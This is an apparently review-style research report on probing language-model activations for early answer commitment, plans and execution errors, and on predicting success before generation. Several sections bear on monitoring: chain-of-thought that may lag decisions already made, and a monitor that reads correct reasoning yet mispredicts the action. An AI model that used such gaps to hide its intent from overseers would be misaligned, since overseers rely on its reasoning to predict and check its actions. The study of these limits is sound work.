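On almost all tasks, Tele-Lens's best early prediction was right less often than the model was when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects a rough impression of the answer, not a finished line of reasoning. Their probe may understate the signal because it uses one token at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, and only the attention probes worked. Still, the signal Tele-Lens found is good enough to distinguish between tasks. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning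 whenever the early prediction was very confident, the model skipped it on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and never on Parity. Average accuracy over all twelve tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

A model may change its early answer even when a probe predicts that answer with high confidence. *Reasoning Theater* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions. It then corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

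### When the answer stops changing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point after which a model no longer changes its answer. They cut the chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and looked for the largest single rise in the probability of its preferred answer. In GPT-OSS-20B this rise was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the model's shift toward its final answer.

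Depending on the task, that sentence came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the answer settles early not simply because the model recalls it. They also found that model family mattered more than difficulty. Difficulty may therefore explain the contrast between Parity and general knowledge better than it explains differences between models on problems that need some reasoning.

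The text after the boundary often included rechecking and expressions of doubt but had little effect on the answer. On competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The original answer survived in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. Corrupting enough of the later text can evidently still mislead the model.

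Before the boundary, many runs contained confident guesses that the model later dropped. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same wrong guesses. An observer who takes the first confident answer as the model's decision will sometimes record one of these. An answer probe is therefore more useful if it estimates how likely the current answer is to last than if it measures how confident the model is now.

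### Planning a route through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B square grids containing walls and a goal to see how many separate steps the model had fixed in advance. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide, and the model moved up, down, left or right one cell at a time.

The researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. The decoder had to output all ten at once so that it couldn't guess later moves from its own earlier predictions, for example by repeating "right", instead of decoding them from the activations.

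The best decoder identified the model's next move 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about that move, and 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning. The best accuracy for all of the first five moves together was only 7.3%, using the activations from before the reasoning. Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier activations were better for longer ones. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the overall route and towards the next action.

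Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations clearly contain some information about the route. But anyone who knows roughly where the goal is could also beat guessing, because the model usually heads towards it. The decoded five-move plan is wrong about at least one move more than 90% of the time.

The model may have had a five-move plan despite the low figure, because it reasons again before each move and samples its output, so it can depart from a plan it held at the start. The decoder's success doesn't prove that there was a plan either, since the decoder might work out a route itself from information about the grid. Sion raises this problem for any decoded future, which may reflect the present state of the task or the decoder's own computation. As a check, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders of different sizes. The largest was not consistently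 the best, which is some evidence that the decoder wasn't working out the route itself, though a large decoder might also perform worse because it had only 3,000 training examples.

Some of the model's bad moves might have been good on the grid as the model represented it. The researchers used another probe to decode a map of the grid from the activations, then calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves. The decoded map is also an imperfect account of what guides the model. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one.

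A model can seem to plan less far ahead once probes of its activations are compared with predictions from the text alone. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. The researchers labelled each main event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Activation probes predicted these labels better than base rates alone at least four events ahead. The researchers then trained other predictors on a separate text model's numerical summaries of the story so far, and the probes beat these only for the next event. The probes' success further ahead might therefore come from how similar stories usually continue.

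### The final answer or the next word

While reasoning about a question, a model often names answers it later rejects. Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe that decodes "Ben" at that point may have detected only the next word, even if "Ben" is also the final answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. They used puzzles with several possible answers and took activations from the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it had not already named the right one. They kept only runs that ended in the right answer, so the two targets always differed.

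| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

Probes easily decoded the next candidate, but their accuracy on the final answer was barely above chance until the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Someone who tested the probe only one token before the answer might conclude that the model had selected the answer much earlier.

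To check that the probe could have found an answer signal, Han and colleagues added an artificial one to the activations. In both models, the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. The probe could still have missed a natural signal that was weaker or took a different form.

The pattern didn't hold in a further test, which used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, MMLU questions, and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention. At one layer, accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. The final answer was decodable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

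That result supports the claim that answers to general-knowledge questions can be present early. But the task, model, probe and positions all differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of their probes failed to train.

An exploratory experiment suggests that researchers can change which candidate a model names next without changing its conclusion. In Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with activations from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The effect on the next name is unsurprising, since the replacement activations contained what the model needed to write that name. The small effect on the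 answer is more informative, although the experiment was not designed to rule out a modest influence.

### Rhymes that probes can decode but models don't use

A model's activations may contain information about the distant future that has no influence on what the model does. Rhyming couplets make a good test because the end of the first line restricts a word that the model will write much later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and had them write the second. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line.

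In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, probes on the line break did much better than probes on the first word of the new line. The line break wouldn't stand out if the activations steadily lost or gained information as the rhyme approached. The model may prepare its rhyme there, or the line break may pick up the sound of "fright" from the preceding words and nothing later uses it.

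Ma and Rui distinguished these possibilities with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They then copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of completions that took the new rhyme when they replaced every layer at that position:

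| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the word "fright" itself, despite the strong probe results for the largest Qwen and Llama models. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The test used only five pairs of words, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is very large. Steering the three largest models gave the same result.

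Results from other tasks also show that successful decoding does not guarantee control over a model's behavior. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used patching experiments to follow up Dong and colleagues' work on story animals, and the results cast doubt on whether the decoded information was really a plan. In the grid study, replacing the activations of the tokens used for decoding at a single layer did not change the model's moves. Jung and colleagues' probes worked best on Gemma-4-31B, but steering that model's stories towards more or fewer social events failed. The same steering method worked on OLMo-3.1-32B at high strengths, with some damage to the writing.

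If an intervention fails, the claim that the model is following the decoded plan remains unsupported. The model may still have a plan, since the relevant information may be spread over several layers or positions.

### Plans in code, including a wrong one

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built the causal test into their definition of planning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. A model is planning for a later word if one of its active features meets two criteria:

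1. The feature makes that later word more likely, judging by how it maps onto the model's vocabulary. The paper calls this future-token encoding.
2. Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word disappears from the output. The paper calls this precursor influence.

If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the word appears, the researchers call the case improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word is already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

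They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme "rabbit" after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the test detected no planning. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word.

The same model planned on some simple programming problems and improvised on others. The researchers took 60 problems that its instruction-tuned version could solve and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One planning problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1, so the program needed a "1" to select it. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the "1" appeared, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers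 suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

Having a plan did not guarantee a correct program. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The tuned version solved every problem, but that is because of how the researchers chose them, and the base model may have done worse on the planning problems simply because they are harder. But in some of its failures, the base model was planning for the wrong thing. When asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, the tuned model planned to sort them, while the base model planned towards the word "max", never sorted the digits, and failed.

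The clearest case is a program for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which gives 1, 4 and 10 for the first three. The base model had a feature for the "2" in this formula but also one for a minus sign, which led it to write 1 + 2(n − 1). That gives 1, 3 and 5. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula, so the model had made the mistake by following a faulty plan.

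## How a sound strategy fails in execution

The base version of Gemma-2-2B got the tetrahedral numbers wrong because it followed a faulty formula. A model can also start from the right formula and write the wrong number. This can happen in several ways, some of which would be much easier to detect in advance than others.

### Five kinds of execution error

Suppose a model has to draw up a two-week rota for a hospital ward. It decides to go through the days in order, give each shift to the available nurse with the fewest shifts so far, and then check the finished rota against the ward's rules. Suppose also that this would produce a valid rota if the model did it correctly. It could still fail in these ways:

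| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation slip | The model adds up a nurse's hours and gets 38 instead of 48. |
| Lost track of state | It moves a nurse from Tuesday to Thursday, then later treats the nurse as still working on Tuesday. |
| Omitted constraint | It never applies the rule against a day shift straight after a night shift. |
| Departure from the plan | It hands in the rota without the final check. |
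| Error that leads to more errors | It miscounts one nurse's shifts, then uses the wrong count to assign the rest. |

If the model overlooks a rule from the start, a detailed enough reading of its activations might reveal the oversight before the work begins. But early activations could show at most that a slip in the second week of the rota is likely.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

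P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find the number of steps at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, n is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values follow in the same way:

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
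| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is approximately −(1 − p), so the length of task a model can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, 1 − p. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can finish a task about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues, who use this formula, point out that progress can therefore look slow on single-step tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

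The formula also shows why the same strategy can be a good sign of success on a short task but almost worthless as a sign on a long one. At 99% accuracy per step, a sound method succeeds 95% of the time over 5 steps but 13% of the time over 200.

The derivation assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that the model never corrects itself. Experiments show that neither assumption is reliable.

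### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task to test execution alone by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. The plan is given as one or more of these words on each turn, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to the total.

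If Qwen3-32B had been 99% accurate on every turn, half of its runs would have stayed free of errors until turn 69. Without written reasoning, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns, which corresponds to a constant accuracy of 95.5% at best. Yet its accuracy on the first turn was nearly perfect. The first turn is easier because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. But accuracy also kept falling on later turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so carried-over mistakes alone don't explain the decline.

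To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a record full of errors would plausibly continue with more errors.

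Larger models handled long text better, but they were no better at handling a history that contained mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

Self-conditioning can't explain why so few of Qwen3-32B's runs reached turn 15 without an error. A run fails on that measure at its first mistake, before the model has any mistakes to imitate. The effect matters more in tasks where a model could recover from a mistake, since it makes new errors more likely while the model is trying to recover.

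Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. Leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the record may also have helped. Models without reasoning did better when the researchers deleted older turns, but that only works if the task requires only the latest total.

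Asking models to recheck their totals was less effective. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, the researchers looked for the longest sum that each model could get right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows what the compounding formula implies about each model's error rate:

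| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are rates of uncorrected error, since a reasoning model can fix a mistake before answering. They apply only to a very simple kind of step.

Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures on more realistic tasks, from three benchmarks for agents (models that act over many steps, for example by using tools). They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the problem that caused it is still there.

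### When errors are not independent

Self-correction can greatly increase the number of steps a model completes before it fails. If a model makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. Half its runs then fail by step 693 instead of step 69.

Errors may also cluster in certain runs. Suppose that half of a model's runs are perfect and the other half are 98% accurate on each step. Average accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that half the runs will complete 69 steps without an error. The actual figure is 62%, because all the errors fall in one half of the runs. An observer who knew which half a run belonged to could predict its outcome much better than one who knew only the average.

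*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives theoretical grounds to expect that errors are not independent. It treats a wrong token as the result of small deviations from an ideal calculation that add up until they cross a threshold. It argues that these deviations are correlated because the attention mechanism processes all the tokens with the same fixed matrices. If so, the chance of an error-free output is not a fixed per-token accuracy raised to the power of the output's length.

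Another argument starts from the fact that some tokens are much harder to get right than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from those that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. It cites an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. If a text has n tokens, of which k are key, and the two kinds have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

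P(no errors) = (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each token in a 1,000-token text had a 1% chance of being wrong, the text would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 of the tokens carried that risk and the rest were always right, it would be error-free about 40% of the time.

This is a big improvement, but success still falls exponentially if key tokens remain 9% of the text. The decline slows only if key tokens become rarer as the text goes on, for example because the model has already settled the main facts. That may happen in an essay, but it is less likely in a long multiplication, where every extra digit adds calculations that must be right.

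### Right plan, wrong arithmetic

Sorting failures by hand shows more directly how often a sound approach goes wrong. The best example so far is the LLaDA experiment in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, where 59% of the 169 failures were arithmetic errors and only 16% came from a misleading plan. The model did not ignore the plan in any of them.

These percentages depend heavily on which failures the study classified. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempted 1,319 school-level word problems using plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, and the study classified the 169 it still got wrong. Each plan was about 100 tokens long and combined a strategy with key facts. The plans had probably already prevented many of LLaDA's strategic mistakes, so execution errors would make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The percentages don't show how LLaDA fails when it works alone.

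The same study altered the plans to find out which parts the model used:

| Added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's plan | 86.9% |
| The same plan, shuffled | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| A plan with the right strategy but wrong numbers | 74.5% |
| A plan with the wrong strategy | 59.3% |

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, a plan with the wrong strategy lowered performance by 16.3 percentage points compared with no plan, while a plan with the wrong numbers lowered it by 1.1. The paper's conclusion that strategy matters is well supported, but its claim that values don't is too strong. Compared with the original plan, wrong numbers lowered performance by 12.4 points, which is more than the plan had added, and left the model doing worse than it did with random tokens.

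### Lost state and missing constraints

Planning problems give a model more to keep track of than a short word problem does. *PlanningBench* contains 467 of them, including rotas, delivery routes and the allocation of supplies, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, checks each solution against a list of requirements. The researchers gave every failed solution one main label, leaving out refusals and blank answers. The results for three of the eleven models were as follows:

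| Main error | GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or assignment | 65.5% | 60.9% | 83.5% |
| Omitted constraint | 15.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% |
| Lost track of state | 11.3% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Missing explanation | 4.6% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong format | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Wrong calculations and assignments were the largest category of error for all eleven models, with the lowest share in Gemini 3.1 Pro and the highest in Qwen3-32B. But this category probably includes some bad strategies, because there was no label for an unsuitable approach. One example would be filling shifts in the order that requests arrive when the problem requires looking ahead.

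The benchmark also shows that a model can meet most individual requirements and still fail to complete a plan. GPT-5.4 met 92% of the individual requirements, but it met every requirement on only 63% of problems. On problems with 15 or more requirements, it met them all 40% of the time. That figure would have been at most 30% if it had failed each requirement independently at its average rate. Its failures may therefore have been concentrated in some solutions, although requirements on long lists might also be easier to meet.

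Omitted constraints are common in everyday programming too. Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against the changes agents had made to public projects, using scripts that other models helped write. On average, the agents complied 59.8% of the time.

Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. If they had forgotten instructions at random, more instructions should have had intermediate compliance scores. Some of the pattern could be an artefact, because an instruction that applied to only one change could only score 0% or 100%. But if the pattern is real, someone who knew which instructions an agent ignores could predict many of these omissions without access to the agent's activations.

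### Agents that leave their plan

LLaDA never ignored its plan, but agents often depart from theirs, perhaps partly because they have many more opportunities to do so. After each action, an agent reads the result and chooses its next action, and the plan is only one part of a growing text.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting. A program checked whether each agent carried out its declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench), only 12% to 45% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. The paper's summary gives the range as 22% to 45%, but its results include the 12% figure, for Gemma-4-26B on software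 repairs.

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. A constant 80% chance of following each step would produce almost the same numbers. For Gemma-4-26B, the share fell from 50% to 5%, much more than a constant chance per step would produce. These figures are rough because it is often unclear whether an agent followed a plan. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the program's judgments agreed with those of two human annotators at 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.35.

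The researchers then built separate control programs for four kinds of plan, so that the software enforced the plan's structure. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld were these:

| How the agent worked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No declared plan | 0.44 |
| Its own plan in an ordinary loop | 0.48 |
| Fixed plan, never revised | 0.56 |
| Plan revised after each step | 0.63 |
| Its own choice of the four kinds, enforced | 0.72 |
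| Task split into subtasks for separate workers | 0.84 |
| Several plans tried and the best result chosen | 0.92 |

Oota and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.48 to 0.92 to better execution, but the method that reached 0.92 gets several attempts at each task. When they gave an ordinary agent three attempts and the same way of choosing between them, it closed part of the gap but stayed 0.12 to 0.38 behind on ALFWorld. The rise from 0.48 to 0.72 is a fairer measure of the benefit of enforcing a model's declared plan. Even that rise includes benefits from revising plans and trying alternatives, which are changes of strategy as much as of execution. Making the agent stick to a fixed plan achieved only 0.56.

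Reading the plans would have given little warning of failure. An AI judge gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans in the ordinary loop an average score of 2.84 out of 3, but fewer than half of those runs succeeded. Across all the methods, the correlation between a plan's score and success was never stronger than 0.18. The scores could hardly have separated successes from failures because nearly all the plans were rated highly, and a person reading only the plans might have had the same problem.

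Programming agents also skip parts of plans that people give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs by four models, from the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-small to GPT-5 mini. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and test the fix. The researchers scored each attempt on how many of these four phases it included, how many came in the right order, and whether it added others. The overall score was the cube root of the product of these three scores, so a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on another.

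The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Devstral-small completed every phase in order but added extra ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often left phases out or changed their order.

Agents followed the plan more closely in runs where they fixed the bug. Hard bugs could explain this by making agents both abandon the plan and fail. But repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced departures and increased the success rate, which is stronger evidence that following the plan helps. Liu and colleagues also found that removing a phase from the instructions hurt performance even when the agent usually skipped that phase.

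A model may work out the right action and immediately do something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game that has several buttons, each with a different average reward. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for buttons tried less often, and presses the button with the highest total.

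The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. The model correctly identified the button with the highest total in 87% of cases, but it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the correct button only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, so the exact split is uncertain, but with either figure the model usually failed to act on a correct calculation.

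The failure seems specific to trying new things. When the researchers made the model press every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. Training smaller Gemma 2 models on the game with reinforcement learning also made them explore more. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the result may not hold for newer ones. But it shows that a monitor could read a model's reasoning correctly, see that the model had properly applied a sound method, and still mispredict what it would do.

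### How much the strategy still matters

The share of failures caused by bad execution is not a fixed property of a model. Suppose a model picks a sound strategy 90% of the time, an unsound strategy always fails, and the model carries out each step with 99% accuracy. The balance then depends on the length of the task:

| Steps | Overall failure rate | Share of failures due to execution |
|---|---|---|
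| 5 | 14% | 31% |
| 50 | 46% | 78% |
| 200 | 88% | 89% |

The model chooses its strategy equally well in all three rows. Strategy could therefore look like the main problem in a study of short tasks, and execution in a study of long ones, even if both studies tested the same model. Some real tasks also require the model to choose its approach again every few steps, which would raise the share of strategic failures on long tasks.

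Experiments that change the strategy confirm that it matters. With plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, LLaDA solved 71% of the word problems it had got wrong on its own, but failed 8% of those it had got right. Some plans happened to contain the answer, but *Think First, Diffuse Fast* estimates that this accounts for at most 1.4 points of the 11.6-point gain in accuracy. Plans from the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 75.6% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that programming agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

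Many plans are also wrong before an agent takes any action. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for complete plans, including the exact tool calls, and had an AI judge grade them without running them. GPT-5's plans were correct in 74.5% of 1,109 cases, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For all three, the most common fault was breaking a constraint, which affected 16% to 24% of plans. In 400 further tasks, improving the plans with feedback based on the benchmark led to better results when three other models carried them out.

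Adding irrelevant tools to the available ones reduced GPT-5's share of correct plans from 77.3% to 55.4% on a smaller set of tasks. Here the difficulty was choosing what to do, so someone who could read the intended strategy and knew which tools the task required could have caught some of the failures.

### Execution errors that hide a misunderstanding

A failure that looks like an execution error may have begun with a misreading of the task. *ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor et al., 2025) tested models on writing short programs for an office assistant, such as one that reschedules meetings. It uses "execution error" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a program that crashes while running. The researchers repaired a small sample of the crashed programs by hand. Only 48% of GPT-4o's and 25% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's then did what the user wanted, so many of them had other faults too.

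For the more capable models from OpenAI and Google, a larger share of errors came from programs that ran without crashing but did the wrong thing. These models all date from 2024, so the proportions are probably out of date. Sun and colleagues report that three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, misunderstood the basic goal in only about 1% of plans. Models evidently miss details of a request much more often than they misunderstand its purpose.

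A request in the study by Coca and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify such a failure. A user says that Ari and James are on holiday next month and asks who will be away for longer. The model's program adds up all the holidays each of them has booked, in any month. If the model represented the question as being about next month only but left out that restriction when writing the program, it made an execution error. If it represented the question as being about all holidays, it correctly carried out a strategy that was wrong for the task. The program is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the model represented the request. Arghal and colleagues tried to get similar evidence in their grid tasks by checking whether a wrong move would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations.

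## Predicting success before the model starts to answer

Researchers can partly predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model writes any of it, by using correctness probes at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions, and later studies extended the method to trivia, mathematics and programming. Activations recorded in advance therefore contain some information about the model's success as well as its strategy. But the probes may be detecting how hard or familiar a question is, rather than how the model will carry out the work.

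### Expected success rate

A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Its expected success rate on that question is the chance that a single attempt is right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* defines it as

s(π, q) = E[1(a = y*)]

Here π is the model with its sampling settings, q is the question, a is a sampled answer and y* is the correct one. The term in brackets is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is a probability. To estimate it, researchers sample K answers and count:

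estimate = (number of right answers) / K

The typical error of this estimate is √(s(1 − s)/K). If the true rate s is 70%, the error is about 6 percentage points with K = 50 samples and 20 points with K = 5. The researchers drew 50 samples per question from small Qwen models but only five from GPT-OSS-20B, which costs more to run, so their estimates for GPT-OSS-20B are much less precise.

Some studies predict a different kind of success, such as whether the most common of five answers is right, or whether at least one of the five is. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success on each attempt and always makes the same mistake when it fails. The most common answer is then right 32% of the time, but at least one answer is right 92% of the time. Other studies predict failure. For example, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026)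 predicts the chance of a wrong answer, which is one minus the expected success rate.

A probe on the prompt would give the right and wrong calculations of 47 × 68 the same score, because the prompt's activations are the same in every run. Telling the two apart requires evidence from after the model starts to write, such as the first 48 tokens of reasoning used in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*.

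Even a perfect estimate of the expected success rate can therefore have a modest AUROC. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on each of 100 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 100, and answers each once. It should get about 140 right and 60 wrong, which makes 8,400 pairs of a success and a failure. Ranking the easier questions first orders 4,500 pairs correctly and 500 wrongly, and ties on 3,400. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74. A much higher score is possible only if the model's chance of success varies more across questions.

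### From trivia to word problems

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a correctness probe trained on one subject works on others. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token of the question. They then took a difference of averages, as Cox and colleagues did, but for right and wrong answers instead of "yes" and "no":

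w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

To score a new question with activations h, they measured how far h lies along this direction from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The researchers calculated the direction from general trivia questions and applied it to other datasets without retraining.

They compared it with two alternatives. One was a predictor trained on the same trivia questions but given only the question, in the form of a numerical summary from a separate OpenAI model. The other was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. Averaging the published AUROCs over the six models gives these results:

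| Questions | Activation direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text predictor did slightly better than the activation-based predictor on trivia, but it lost much more of its accuracy on the other factual questions. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's chances of success that does not depend on the subjects in the training data.

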